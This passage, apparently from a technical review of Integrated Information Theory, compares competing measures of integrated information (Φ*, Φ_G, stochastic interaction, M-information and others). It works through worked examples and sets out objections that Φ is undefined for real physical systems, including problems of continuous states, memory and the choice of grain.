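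Proponents don't present these choices as proved. Albantakis and colleagues call IIT a work in progress and say that some details remain open, including how to treat background conditions and ties. Both were among the points that needed an explicit decision when Mayeux used definitions of IIT 4.0 written for a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof.

Each system could still have one true Φ. If the amount of consciousness is a definite fact, at most one formula gives it correctly in every case. But it doesn't follow that the axioms identify that formula, and the theorem covers only one part of the formula.

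### Whether the requirements follow from the axioms

A separate objection is that the postulates about physical systems don't follow logically from the axioms about experience, so they don't inherit the certainty the axioms are supposed to have. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives epiphenomenalism as a counterexample. Epiphenomenalists believe that conscious states exist and have causes but never cause anything themselves. Their position may be wrong, but it isn't contradictory, so the existence of experience doesn't logically imply causal power.

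According to the encyclopedia, Tononi replied in a 2015 article that the step is an inference to the best explanation, in which scientists accept a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. He argues that a system's causal power over itself is the most satisfying explanation of how an experience can exist for itself. Albantakis and colleagues speak more modestly of inference to "a good explanation", which should be simple, precise and consistent, cover many facts and make testable predictions.

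The current wording of the existence postulate is also less vulnerable to the counterexample. It requires the physical system underlying consciousness to have causal power, and an epiphenomenalist can agree that neurons affect one another. The epiphenomenalist would instead dispute IIT's further claim that the experience *is* the system's structure of causes and effects. According to the encyclopedia, one could accept all the physical requirements without accepting that identity. It suggests simplicity as a reason to accept the identity, which is a respectable reason but again not a proof.

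The information axiom raises a more serious problem for an exact Φ. Hardly anyone would deny the axiom, which says that an experience is this one and not another. The corresponding postulate says that the system must pick out a single cause state and a single effect state, but a full set of probabilities over all possible next states is just as specific, because it differs from every other set. IIT 3.0 already had an information axiom, yet it compared whole distributions. The same feature of experience has therefore supported two mathematical readings, and the uniqueness theorem needs the newer one because specificity is one of the theorem's three properties.

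Barrett and colleagues question exclusion even as an axiom. They consider it a reasonable assumption but say that, unlike the other axioms, it isn't obvious from introspection. Albantakis and colleagues maintain that every experience plainly has definite contents. Even if they are right that experience has borders, it doesn't follow that those borders lie where φ_s is highest. They make that connection with the principle of maximal existence, and they offer this principle, too, as a good explanation.

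Proponents can reply that a theory should be judged as a whole. *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* describes the successive definitions of integrated information as attempts to tighten the link from axioms to postulates to mathematics. On this view, revisions bring researchers closer to the one correct formula, and experiments can show whether they are making progress. The best-supported prediction, that Φ is higher in waking and dreaming than in dreamless sleep or anesthesia, does little to distinguish between formulas, since many measures of complexity could show the same pattern. Albantakis and colleagues point to a more demanding prediction, that the part of the brain with the highest φ_s should be the part that clinical and experimental evidence links to consciousness. Testing this could in principle decide between dividing by *m* and dividing by √*m*, but only if someone could calculate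 φ_s for the competing brain regions.

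## The view that several practical measures are enough

Nobody can calculate φ_s for a brain region, and most researchers who study integration in recorded brain activity use one of several simpler quantities instead. Mediano, Seth, Barrett and other researchers defend this practice under the name weak IIT, as distinct from strong IIT, the official theory, which has a single true Φ. They claim only that some aspects of consciousness vary with how a system combines information, and they expect experiments to show which measure goes with which aspect.

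The best argument for this view is that science often does well without a single privileged number. Economists describe incomes with a mean, a median and several indices of inequality, which can move in opposite directions. Each has an exact definition, and economists pick the one that suits their question. To test whether integration falls when a person loses consciousness, a researcher needs a measure that has a clear meaning and works on real data, but it doesn't have to equal Φ. Mediano and colleagues treat the measures they compare as ways to quantify a balance between parts that act independently and parts that act as one. They advise caution about calling any of these measures an approximation of official Φ.

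### How one measure became two

Most of the practical measures are based on the whole-minus-parts formula of IIT 2.0, which gives all past states equal weight. This weighting does not work well outside small models. It can't be applied to a voltage that can take any value, because no probability distribution is uniform over an infinite range. Tegmark points out that if all states were equally likely, a typical neuron would fire about half the time, which is more extreme than its activity during an epileptic seizure.

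Barrett and Seth proposed in 2011 to calculate integrated information from the states that a system visits when left to run. Such observational measures can be estimated from a recording, although they describe what a system tends to do rather than everything it could do.

Let X be the state of the whole system at one moment and Y its state at the next, with X_i and Y_i for part *i*. I(X;Y) is the mutual information between the two moments, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. Averaged over present states, the 2008 measure can be written in two ways:

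I(X;Y) − Σ I(X_i;Y_i)

Σ H(X_i|Y_i) − H(X|Y)

The first expression is the information lost by splitting the system, and the second is the uncertainty gained. Because I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), the second exceeds the first by Σ H(X_i) − H(X). If all past states are equally likely, the parts are independent, so their entropies add up to the entropy of the whole and the excess is zero. In a recording, the parts are usually correlated, so the excess is positive. For two parts, it equals their mutual information at a single moment.

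The single formula therefore became two, called whole-minus-sum integrated information and stochastic interaction. The mathematician Nihat Ay had already derived the second in work on complexity. Mediano and colleagues consider both equally valid counterparts of the 2008 measure. Both are easy to calculate for Gaussian variables and can be estimated statistically when the distribution is unknown.

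In *Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective*, Oizumi, Amari and colleagues (2015) argue that integrated information should never be negative or exceed I(X;Y), because it is meant to be part of the information that the whole system carries over time. The 2008 measure stays within both bounds, but each of the two measures derived from it breaks one.

Whole-minus-sum can be negative. Tegmark's example is a pair of bits that never change and always match. The whole carries 1 bit about its past, and so does each part, so the formula subtracts the same bit twice and gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Mediano and colleagues note that a negative value makes sense if one reads the measure as a balance between synergy (information available only from the parts jointly) and redundancy (information available from each part separately). A positive balance shows that the whole predicts better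 than its parts, but a negative balance doesn't rule this out, because redundancy may be hiding some synergy.

Stochastic interaction can exceed the upper bound. Two unconnected units that receive fresh noise at every step carry no information about their past, so their upper bound is zero. But if the noise in the two units has a correlation of 0.9, their stochastic interaction is about 1.2 bits. Tegmark calls it debatable whether this should count as integration. Nothing passes between the units, but the same outside information flows into both.

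### Measures designed to avoid these problems

Oizumi and colleagues' own proposal, Φ*, starts from the task of inferring a system's past state from its present state. Someone who uses the true probabilities can extract I(X;Y) bits. Someone who wrongly assumes that the parts run independently uses *q*(Y|X), the product of the separate probabilities *p*(Y_i|X_i), and extracts a smaller amount, I*. The measure is the loss:

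Φ* = I(X;Y) − I*

I* = max over β of {Σ *p*(x,y) log *q*(y|x)^β − Σ *p*(y) log [Σ *p*(x) *q*(y|x)^β]}

The exponent β adjusts how strongly the mistaken decoder weights its evidence. For Tegmark's matching bits, ignoring one bit loses no information, so Φ* is 0 instead of −1. The measure stays within both bounds and equals the 2008 measure when states are equally weighted. Its main drawback is that it can't be written in terms of ordinary entropies, and workable formulas exist only for discrete and Gaussian systems. Mediano and colleagues found that the published Gaussian formula was wrong and derived a corrected one, though the simulations published with the original were right.

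Geometric integrated information, Φ_G, compares the system with its best imitation among systems whose parts do not influence one another. In Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari (2015), in *A unified framework for information integration based on information geometry*, the definition is

Φ_G = min over *q* of D(*p*‖*q*), where *q*(Y_i|X) = *q*(Y_i|X_i) for every part

and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The condition removes any influence of one part's past on another part's present, but allows the parts to remain correlated at the same moment. Stochastic interaction is also a distance to a best imitation, but it requires the present states of the parts to be independent once the past is known. The imitation therefore can't reproduce shared noise, and the measure counts that noise as integration. The imitations allowed for Φ_G include systems whose past and present are unrelated. The distance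 to the nearest of those is I(X;Y), so Φ_G can't exceed it.

Amari, Tsuchiya and Oizumi (2017), in *Geometry of Information Integration*, favor Φ_G because it removes only the influences between parts. They also considered deleting the direct links between each part's past and the other's present in an undirected graph, but in a Gaussian system the best imitation built this way still contains influences between the parts. Φ_G is the hardest of these measures to calculate because it has no general closed formula, so a computer has to search for the best imitation.

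Allowing correlations at the same moment also has a drawback, which can be seen in the mutual copiers. Suppose an imitation gives each unit a random next state, but makes the two next states match exactly when the two previous states matched. This imitation is allowed because neither unit's next state depends on the other unit's past. Yet the pair carries 1 bit about its joint past that neither unit carries alone, even though the system is supposed to be split. This is the best possible imitation, so the mutual copiers have a Φ_G of 1 bit, half of what the 2008 measure gives.

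Integrated synergy, ψ, which Virgil Griffith proposed, measures how much the past says about the next state that the parts' pasts don't say separately:

ψ = I(X;Y) − I_∪(X_1, X_2, …; Y)

The union information, I_∪, is all the information the parts provide individually, with repeated information counted once. Identifying the repeated information is difficult. For two parts, I(X;Y) consists of information unique to the first, information unique to the second, redundancy and synergy, but standard information theory supplies only three equations for these four unknowns. Solving for them requires a separate definition of redundancy, and researchers disagree about which to use.

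The choice of formula for union information changes ψ even for the mutual copiers. For discrete systems, Mediano and colleagues use the smallest mutual information consistent with what each part provides about the next state. Each copier's past determines the other's next state, so the union information is the full 2 bits and ψ is zero. For Gaussian systems, they use the information from the most informative part alone. Applied to the copiers, that rule would give a union information of 1 bit and a ψ of 1 bit.

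Causal density takes a different approach and averages the flow of information between pairs:

CD = average over all pairs *i* ≠ *j* of I(X_i; Y_j | the rest of X)

Each term in causal density is a transfer entropy, which measures how much one part's current state improves the prediction of another part's next state when the current states of all the other parts, including the one being predicted, are already known. Causal density is zero when the parts don't interact, and also when they are so alike that none adds information to the rest. Existing software can calculate it, even for continuous variables with an unknown distribution. Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari object that the transfer entropies can add up to more than the total information, I(X;Y). For example, if two units are both on when exactly one of them was on at the previous step, and both off otherwise, each transfer entropy is 1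 bit. The sum is then 2 bits, but the whole system carries only 1 bit about its past. This objection applies to the sum, whereas Mediano and colleagues use the average, which they prove never exceeds I(X;Y). The average still doesn't directly measure whether the whole exceeds its parts.

A newer proposal is M-information, from Liardi, Blackburne and colleagues (2025), in *A scalable estimator of higher-order information in complex dynamical systems*. It separates what pairs of variables can explain from what they can't:

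W = min of I_q(X;Y) over all *q* with *q*(X_i,Y_j) = *p*(X_i,Y_j) for every *i* and *j*

M = I(X;Y) − W

W is the least information a system can carry over time if the relation between each unit's past and each unit's present is the same as in the real system. M is the rest of the information, which depends on three or more variables at once. The calculation needs no minimum information partition. For Gaussian systems it is a convex optimization problem, so a search that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck short of the minimum. With 10,000 samples, Liardi and colleagues found errors in W below 1% at every system size they tested. They first transform non-Gaussian recordings to fit a Gaussian model, which adds an assumption.

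Liardi and colleagues' uniqueness theorem, like that of Barbosa and colleagues, depends on what they require. They assume that lower-order information depends only on pairs, that neither lower-order nor higher-order information is negative, and that every system has a counterpart with the same pairs and no higher-order information. If the last assumption fails, M is only a lower bound on the higher-order information. Their measure also excludes some information that the 2008 formula counted. The mutual copiers score zero because each unit's next state depends on a single earlier state, so pairs explain everything. This is reasonable for a measure of higher-order information, but it means M-information can't stand in for the quantity in IIT 2.0, which is at its maximum for the mutual copiers.

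### Two linear units

A model with two units shows how far the measures can diverge as a single number changes. Oizumi and colleagues used it to test Φ*, and Mediano and colleagues to compare six measures. Each unit has a continuous state. Its next state is 0.4 times its own current state plus 0.4 times the other unit's, plus Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. The noise in the two units has a correlation *c*, as if a common source disturbed both, and *c* can be raised without changing the connections.

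Let S be the sum of the two states. Its next value is 0.8S plus noise with a variance of 2(1 + *c*). In the long run its variance V stays constant, so

V = 0.64V + 2(1 + *c*), which gives V = 2(1 + *c*)/0.36

Both units receive the same input, 0.4S, which has a variance of 0.16V = (8/9)(1 + *c*). With the noise added, each unit has a variance of (17 + 8*c*)/9, and their covariance is (8 + 17*c*)/9.

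Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of ρ share −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits of information. The past affects the present only through S, and the correlation between S and its next value is 0.8, so I(X;Y) = −½ log₂ 0.36 = 0.74 bits. This value doesn't depend on *c*, because correlated noise raises the variance of S and the variance of the noise added to S in the same proportion.

A single unit's correlation with its own next state does depend on *c*:

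10(1 + *c*)/(17 + 8*c*)

Each unit's correlation with its own past rises from 0.59 at *c* = 0 to 0.79 at *c* = 0.9, so its information about that past rises from 0.306 to 0.691 bits. Whole-minus-sum therefore falls from 0.737 − 2 × 0.306 = 0.12 bits to 0.737 − 2 × 0.691 = −0.65 bits, and it crosses zero when *c* is only about 0.15.

Stochastic interaction adds back the information that the units share at a single moment. As *c* rises from 0 to 0.9, the units' correlation at one moment, (8 + 17*c*)/(17 + 8*c*), rises from 0.47 to 0.96, and the information they share rises from 0.18 to 1.89 bits. Stochastic interaction therefore rises from 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.30 bits to −0.65 + 1.89 = 1.24 bits, which is well above the 0.74 bits that the system carries in total.

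Working through the other formulas gives the rest of this table. The last column shows the mutual copiers, with all states equally weighted.

| Measure, in bits | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 0.9 | Mutual copiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total, I(X;Y) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 2 |
| Whole-minus-sum | 0.12 | −0.29 | −0.65 | 2 |
| Stochastic interaction | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.24 | 2 |
| Φ* | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 2 |
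| Φ_G | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Synergy, ψ | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Causal density | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1 |
| M-information | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0 |

Synergy falls because the units become nearly interchangeable. At *c* = 0, one unit's past gives 0.46 of the 0.74 bits about the pair's next state. At *c* = 0.9 it gives 0.71, and the second unit's past adds little. M-information falls for a similar reason. All four pairwise relations between past and present are equally strong here, so two identical units could reproduce them. W then equals the information in one of these relations. It rises from 0.31 to 0.69 bits, which leaves less for M.

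Φ* approaches zero because adjusting β can correct the decoder's error. When the noise is highly correlated, a decoder that treats the units as independent counts almost the same evidence twice. Lowering β to about 0.55 roughly halves the weight of the evidence, and hardly any information is lost. Φ_G stays constant because, for every value of *c*, the best approximation without connections between the units multiplies each unit's own state by about 0.62 and differs from the actual system by the same amount.

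As the noise correlation *c* rises, integration rises, falls or stays the same, depending on the measure. Mediano and colleagues favor ψ, Φ* and causal density, because all three fall as the noise becomes more correlated and rise as the connections become stronger. They want a measure that is high only when the parts are both connected and distinct, and correlated noise makes the parts less distinct. Amari and colleagues want a measure of the influence between parts, and by that standard a constant value is correct because the connections haven't changed. The example fits weak IIT well, since each group can be right about the quantity it set out to measure, but it is less helpful for deciding whether the system with more correlated noise is more conscious.

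Measures can also disagree because they cut a system differently. The two-unit model does not show this, since it can be cut in only one way. For larger systems, whole-minus-sum and stochastic interaction were introduced with a minimum partition adjusted for the entropy of the parts, ψ with an unadjusted minimum partition, and Φ*, Φ_G and causal density with the finest partition. The adjustment is especially doubtful for continuous variables, whose entropy depends on the units of measurement. Recording in millivolts instead of volts could change which cut has the lowest adjusted value. Mediano and colleagues avoided the problem by cutting every network into equal halves, so that any differences in how the measures ranked the networks came from the formulas.

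### Tegmark's taxonomy

Tegmark started from the choices that any such formula has to make, and asked how many combinations were worth keeping. In his scheme, measuring integration across a cut takes four choices:

- How to replace the system's real dynamics with separate dynamics for each part (five options). One can treat input from the other part as random noise, with either equal or observed probabilities, or look for the separate dynamics that fit best. "Best" can mean best when the present state is unknown, best for a known present state, or best on average over present states.
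- Which probabilities to compare (four options): those for both moments together, the next state of the whole, the next state of one part, or the past state of one part.
- What to assume about the present state (three options). It can be known, unknown, or unknown with the parts treated as independent.
- How to measure the distance between two distributions (seven options), including the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the earth mover's distance.

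Multiplying the options gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 7 = 420 measures. Many are undefined, always zero or identical to others. For instance, the best fit with an unknown state is the same as the best fit on average. Tegmark then focused on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, mainly because it let him find the best-fitting separate dynamics with algebra instead of a slow numerical search. This left 21 formulas.

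He judged them against several requirements: a measure should never be negative, should be zero for parts that don't interact, should stay finite for continuous variables, and shouldn't be zero for every deterministic system. The last requirement rules out choosing the separate dynamics that best fit a known state. In a deterministic system, the present state completely determines the next, so separate dynamics can match it perfectly and even the mutual copiers would score zero. Other formulas failed because they could be positive for parts that don't interact, or because they were always close to zero and mostly measured how poor a particular choice of separate dynamics was.

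Nine formulas remained. Six of these give zero for one-way influence between two parts, but each does so for only one of the two directions. Tegmark's example of one-way influence is the retina, which affects the rest of the brain without being affected by it. To get zero whichever way the influence runs, he followed IIT's rule of keeping the lower of the cause and effect values, which combined the six formulas into three. One of the three, for example, measures how much one part's state improves the prediction of the other part's future, and how much it improves the prediction of that part's past, then takes the lower value. With the measure from IIT 3.0, his final list has seven entries.

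Tegmark's short list doesn't settle which measure is best, even by his own criteria. The measure from IIT 3.0 and one of the three combined measures can't handle continuous variables. Φ* is also on the list, but like several others it can be positive when influence runs only one way. The list includes stochastic interaction under another name. For a system whose statistics don't change over time, this measure equals the distance between the system and its best separate approximation, which Tegmark considers a natural definition. Oizumi and colleagues fault it because it can exceed I(X;Y), but Tegmark doesn't require integrated information to stay below that value, so this doesn't disqualify it. Mediano and colleagues point out that Φ_G and ψ lie outside the taxonomy. Different reasonable requirements would have produced a different short list.

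### What several measures can show together

Liardi and colleagues give a good example of why a researcher might want more than one quantity. They analyzed recordings from 128 electrodes on the right side of a macaque's brain while it was awake, asleep or sedated with the anesthetic propofol. Earlier work on the same data had found that the balance between higher-order and lower-order information was higher in wakefulness, which could mean more higher-order information or less lower-order information. Liardi and colleagues calculated both and found that M-information, as a share of the total, was higher during wakefulness than during sleep or sedation, while W didn't differ significantly. The change was therefore in the higher-order information, which a single score for integration would not have shown.

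This is still modest evidence about consciousness. The recordings came from one animal, and Liardi and colleagues calculated M for pairs of electrodes before averaging, so the result doesn't show how integrated the cortex was as a whole. In their second experiment, in which mice did a visual task, M was highest when the animals chose correctly and lowest when they watched passively. The mice were awake throughout, so M can vary with attention or task performance while an animal stays conscious. Weak IIT can accommodate this because it allows a measure to track one aspect of consciousness rather than its overall level, but finding out which aspect M tracks would take further experiments.

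Having many measures also makes it easier to find a positive result by chance. A researcher can choose among at least seven formulas, several kinds of partition and any number of time steps, and some combination will probably give different values for waking and sleep even if integration has nothing to do with consciousness. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the measure and stating the prediction before looking at the data. This precaution matters more for weak IIT than for strong IIT, because strong IIT specifies which quantity has to change.

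Supporters of exact Φ can also compare these measures to early thermometers, which were useful before physicists knew what temperature was and turned out to be imperfect readings of one quantity. But thermometers filled with different liquids mostly agreed about which of two things was hotter. Whole-minus-sum and stochastic interaction move in opposite directions in a system of two units, so they can't both be rough readings of the same thing. That favors treating them as separate quantities, as weak IIT does. A successful experiment with one of them would then support a claim about that measure and leave the existence of a true Φ as uncertain as before.

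## The view that Φ is undefined for real physical systems

Barrett, Mediano and Seth also work with practical measures because they think the official definition gives no number for a brain or any other real object, so there is no true Φ to approximate. Barrett and Mediano (2019) argued this against IIT 3.0 in *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, and Barrett and colleagues argued it again in 2026 against IIT 4.0.

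IIT is meant to describe consciousness as a basic property of physical systems, like mass or charge. If it is one, Barrett and Mediano argue, the formula for it should give every system a value, and no other formula should fit the axioms equally well. They doubt that the quantities that go into the calculation exist. Their objection does not depend on how long the calculation takes, and they accept that a system could have a largest Φ across all grains even if no observer could find it.

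### Distances between states

The earth mover's distance in IIT 3.0 depends on how far apart any two states are. For on-off units, IIT 3.0 counts the units whose states differ. Barrett and Mediano point out that units with more than two levels allow several rules. Suppose two units have levels from 0 to 6, and compare the state (0, 0) with (3, 4) and with (0, 6). Adding up the differences gives distances of 7 and 6, the straight-line distance gives 5 and 6, and the largest single difference gives 4 and 6. Which state is farther away therefore depends on the rule, and the axioms give no reason to prefer one rule over another. The same problem arises for on-off units, where the three rules give distances of 4, 2 and 1 between two states that differ in four units.

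IIT 4.0 removes this difficulty because its intrinsic difference compares two probabilities of the same state, which doesn't require a distance between states. Barrett and Mediano also objected that there was no privileged way to compare two distributions. Barbosa and colleagues have since offered their uniqueness theorem, so the remaining dispute is about the theorem's assumptions and the steps it doesn't cover. The 2026 paper argues on other grounds, but adds that anyone who repairs the definition would still have to prove that no other formula fits the axioms.

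### Quantities without limits

The objection to weighting all states equally also applies to IIT 4.0. As with IIT 2.0, equal weighting fails for a neuron's voltage or any other quantity without exact limits. Albantakis and colleagues avoid the problem only by assuming a finite number of states.

Barrett and Mediano make an exception for quantities with hard limits, but even then the weights depend on how one describes the quantity. Suppose a neuron can fire between 1 and 100 times per second. If all rates in this range are equally likely, the chance of a rate below 10 is 9%. The interval between spikes, which runs from 0.01 to 1 second, describes the neuron's firing just as well. If all intervals are equally likely, the chance of a rate below 10 is 91%.

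A possible repair is to sort the voltages into a finite number of bins, but someone then has to choose the number of bins and their edges. Under IIT, the right choice is whichever gives the highest value, which assumes that a highest value exists. For two units that copy each other exactly and have *k* levels each, φ_s is 2 log₂ *k*. This is 2 ibits for two levels and 20 ibits for 1,024, and it rises without limit as the levels get finer. With noise, the score eventually falls because narrower bins lower the probability of any one bin. A maximum may therefore exist for many realistic systems, but Barrett and colleagues say only that it is uncertain whether the values stay bounded.

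### Systems with memory

A transition probability matrix is well-defined only for a system that is Markovian, or memoryless, and many descriptions of the brain are not. For example, a neuron that has just fired is less likely to fire again for a few milliseconds, so its next state depends on when it last fired as well as on whether it is firing now. Barrett and Mediano cite evidence of memory at scales from scalp recordings down to the currents through single ion channels.

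They illustrate the problem with a random walk. A number S goes up or down by 1 at every step, with equal probability. An observer records only X, which is 1 when S is above some threshold θ and 0 otherwise. To fill in the matrix for X, one needs the probability that X stays at 1:

P(X stays at 1) = Σ P(next S > θ | S = *s*) × P(S = *s* | S > θ), summed over all *s* above θ

The walk can drop below the threshold in one step only from θ + 1, and it does so half the time. The sum therefore comes to

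P(X stays at 1) = 1 − ½ P(S = θ + 1 | S > θ)

The result depends on how likely the walk is to be just above the threshold, which the value of X doesn't determine. The usual approach in IIT would be to weight all positions equally, but there are infinitely many of them. If only the first L positions above the threshold are counted, the result is 1 − 1/(2L), which is 0.5 for one position, 0.95 for ten and 0.995 for a hundred. As L grows without limit, the result approaches 1, which would mean that X never switches off, even though a walk of this kind is certain to cross the threshold again.

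The history of X carries information about the position S. If X has just become 1, S must be at θ + 1, and the chance that X stays at 1 is 0.5. If X has been 1 for exactly two steps, S must be at θ + 2, and the chance is 1. After three steps, S is equally likely to be at θ + 1 or θ + 3, and the chance is 0.75. The matrix has only one entry for this probability, regardless of how long X has been 1.

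Barrett and Mediano considered giving equal weight to every conceivable past and extending the past further back until the result settles. They say this fails for non-ergodic systems such as the random walk, whose statistics may never settle. Equal weights would also include impossible histories, such as those in which X is 1 for exactly two steps.

Kleiner and Tull (2020), in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, generalized IIT into a mathematical scheme that covers both the classical theory and a quantum version. Barrett and colleagues report that Kleiner and Tull suggested memory might stop being a problem if the calculation used a system's whole future path instead of just its next state. Barrett and colleagues reply that the problem returns when one cuts the system. Severing the influence of one part on another means replacing the first part's present state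 with noise, which assigns a probability to each of its possible present states. But if the second part also responds to what the first part did earlier, those probabilities don't determine what the second part will do.

A single grain with memory is enough for their conclusion, because IIT requires the maximum over all grains, and a maximum is undefined if any of the compared values is undefined. A defender of IIT could disqualify every grain that has memory, but that rule would need a justification from the axioms, and it might disqualify descriptions in terms of neurons, which are among the most natural candidates.

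### Proxies and approximations

If Φ has no value for a brain, no measurement of a brain can approximate it. Barrett and colleagues therefore object when researchers say they have approximated Φ in experimental data. On their definition, one quantity approximates another only if both are well-defined and the difference between them has a known limit. Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's for the path of a rocket, because physicists can work out the largest possible error. A country's gross domestic product is only a proxy for its standard of living, because the two tend to be correlated but no formula connects them.

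The same calculation can be an approximation of one thing and a proxy for another. An estimate of the transfer entropy between two signals on the scalp approaches the true value as the recording gets longer, so it is an approximation of that transfer entropy. But it is a proxy for the flow of information between the brain regions underneath, because nobody has a formula that links the signals to what the neurons pass on.

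The perturbational complexity index, the most successful measure IIT has inspired, is a proxy in this sense. To calculate it, researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse, record the electrical response across the scalp and measure how diverse that response is. The index is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anesthesia than in wakefulness, and doctors use it to assess patients with brain injuries. Barrett and colleagues consider this an important achievement but see no way to connect the index mathematically to Φ in any realistic model of a whole brain. They also note that measures of this kind capture at most two of IIT's six axioms, integration and information, so a positive result supports weak IIT as much as the official theory.

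Their distinction doesn't rule out approximating Φ in small models. PyPhi's "cut one" option barely counts as an approximation, because exact Φ must lie between zero and its result. The distinction also holds even if their main argument fails. If each brain did have one exact Φ, the perturbational complexity index and Φ* would still be proxies, because nobody knows how far they could be from it.

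### Choosing the grain

Proponents answer the objections about continuous states and memory by starting from a finer description. To turn a physical object into a matrix, a researcher has to choose a grain and decide what to assume about everything outside the system. A neuron, for example, could be treated as one unit that either fires or doesn't, or as a network of synapses, a cell body and the site where spikes begin. The exclusion postulate is supposed to remove the researcher's choice of grain by requiring whichever one gives the highest φ_s.

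This rule matters because it does not always select the finest description. Hoel and colleagues showed this in 2016, using networks in which they averaged the states of similar units. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi, 2018) extended the result to "black boxes", groups of units whose state is the state of one output unit while the others stay hidden inside. Black boxes fit a neuron better than averaging does, because a neuron's parts do different jobs. Both papers used the measure from IIT 3.0. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) set out the general method for IIT 4.0.

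They begin with micro units, the smallest units that anyone could observe and manipulate. Each has exactly two states. They argue that a third state would require a mechanism inside the unit to tell the states apart, and then the unit wouldn't be the smallest. A macro unit consists of one or more smaller units observed over one or more steps, with a rule that assigns every possible sequence of their states to "on" or "off". Macro units also have only two states, because with more, one could hide any amount of causal power inside a unit, where no partition would reach it. This limit prevents, for example, the rising φ_s of the copiers with *k* levels.

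Their smallest example has two micro units. Each turns on with probability 0.95 if both were on, and with probability 0.05 or 0.06 otherwise. Both are now off. Described as two units they have a φ_s of just 0.005, because when both are off neither one's state says much about the other. Now treat the pair as one macro unit that is on only when both parts are on. If it is on, it stays on with probability 0.95² = 0.90. If it is off, it stays off with probability 0.997. The average of its chances of being off next is 0.547, and the probability that it was off one step ago is 0.91. The lower of its two scores is the one for causes:

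0.91 × log₂(0.997/0.547) = 0.79

Combining two unreliable units gives one reliable unit with about 150 times the φ_s, so according to IIT the coarser description is correct. In a second example, with four micro units, the highest φ_s at the finest grain is 0.044, while a system of two macro units has a φ_s of 1.004.

Marshall and colleagues deal with memory by averaging, as this calculation also shows. When the macro unit is off, its parts could be in any of three states. The method sets them to each of the three with equal probability and averages the results. For macro units that span several steps, it does the same with every sequence of states that counts as "off". Each permitted description therefore gets exactly one matrix, whether or not its states have memory. For a random walk confined to L positions above the threshold and L below, the rule gives the single value 1 − 1/(2L).

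This answers the objection about memory for any system whose finest level is finite and memoryless. However, the result describes an experiment, not how the system usually behaves. For the confined walk, X stays at 1 with probability 1 − 1/(2L) after someone places the walk at random above the threshold, but with probability 0.5 whenever the walk has just crossed it. Equal weights also mean different things at different grains. In the two-unit example, the state in which both parts are on has a weight of 1/4 in the finest description and 1/2 in the macro description. These weights don't contradict each other, because IIT evaluates each grain separately, but each applies only to the description it comes from.

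The reply also requires a finest level with a finite number of states. Barrett and colleagues point out that the best-confirmed theories in physics describe continuous fields in continuous time. They allow that space and time might be discrete at the smallest scales, but IIT is not presented as based on that possibility. Marshall and colleagues, by contrast, hold that a system at the finest grain is nothing more than its transition probability matrix, with no mass, charge or other properties underneath, and they don't treat space and time as fundamental. On that view, physics starts from a finite matrix. This position is consistent, but it assumes something about the world that current physics neither requires nor supports, and exact Φ for real objects depends on that assumption.

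Within a finite system, the search over grains is far larger than the searches at a single grain. The number of rules for turning the states of *m* smaller units over τ steps into "on" and "off" is

2^(2^(*m*τ)) − 2

This gives 14 rules for two units and one step, 65,534 for four units and one step, and about 10^77 for four units and two steps. Marshall and colleagues tried all 14 in their smallest example. In their largest, each macro unit has four parts and spans two steps, so they tested only one promising rule. It gave a φ_s of 1.118, and they concluded only that the maximum is at least that high. A macro unit can also span any number of steps, so even a finite set of micro units has infinitely many candidate grains. Longer spans usually add noise, so some grain probably has the highest φ_s, but a maximum isn't guaranteed to exist when there are infinitely many candidates.

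Few researchers have compared grains in real tissue. Leung and Tsuchiya (2022), in *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*, compared Φ at different timescales in recordings from fruit flies. A full search would also compare different choices of units and their states. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will know a brain's full matrix at the finest grain, and that in practice their method can only suggest which units to consider. They also assume that the matrix stays the same over time, which they call a convenience.

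Even a completed search would settle the grain only for those who accept φ_s as the criterion. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) agrees with IIT that the relevant grain must be a property of the system itself, but it lists other criteria that could select the grain, including effective information, and leaves the choice open. Barrett and Mediano also call it debatable whether consciousness depends on the scale that maximizes Φ at a given moment.

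The rule for choosing the grain does have testable consequences. Marshall and colleagues suggest that if the units in a human brain are minicolumns (small vertical groups of neurons in the cortex), the time step would be about 30 milliseconds, close to the shortest delay at which people notice that two events aren't simultaneous. Changing the timing of spikes should then make no difference to experience if every minicolumn stays in the same macro state, even if the change affects the rest of the brain. Such a result would support the rule, but it wouldn't show that the brain's finest level is finite.

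### What lies outside the system

Searching over grains doesn't determine how to treat the units outside a candidate system. For effects, every version discussed here holds them at their current states. For causes, their state one step earlier matters, and proponents have handled it in three ways. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014), which introduced IIT 3.0, used the outside units' actual past states. The 2022 draft of IIT 4.0 by Albantakis and colleagues used their current states for causes too. The published version calculates the probability of each of their past states from the present state of all units.

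A network of three on-off units, A, B and C, shows how much this can matter. While C is on, A and B copy each other. While C is off, both turn off at the next step. A fair coin sets C at every step. A and B are now off, C is on, and the candidate system is the pair A and B.

C is on, so A and B copy each other, which gives 2 ibits on the effect side. The cause side depends on C's previous state. If C was on, A and B must both have been off, which again gives 2 ibits. If C was off, A and B would both be off now whatever state they were in before, so their present state gives no information about their previous one.

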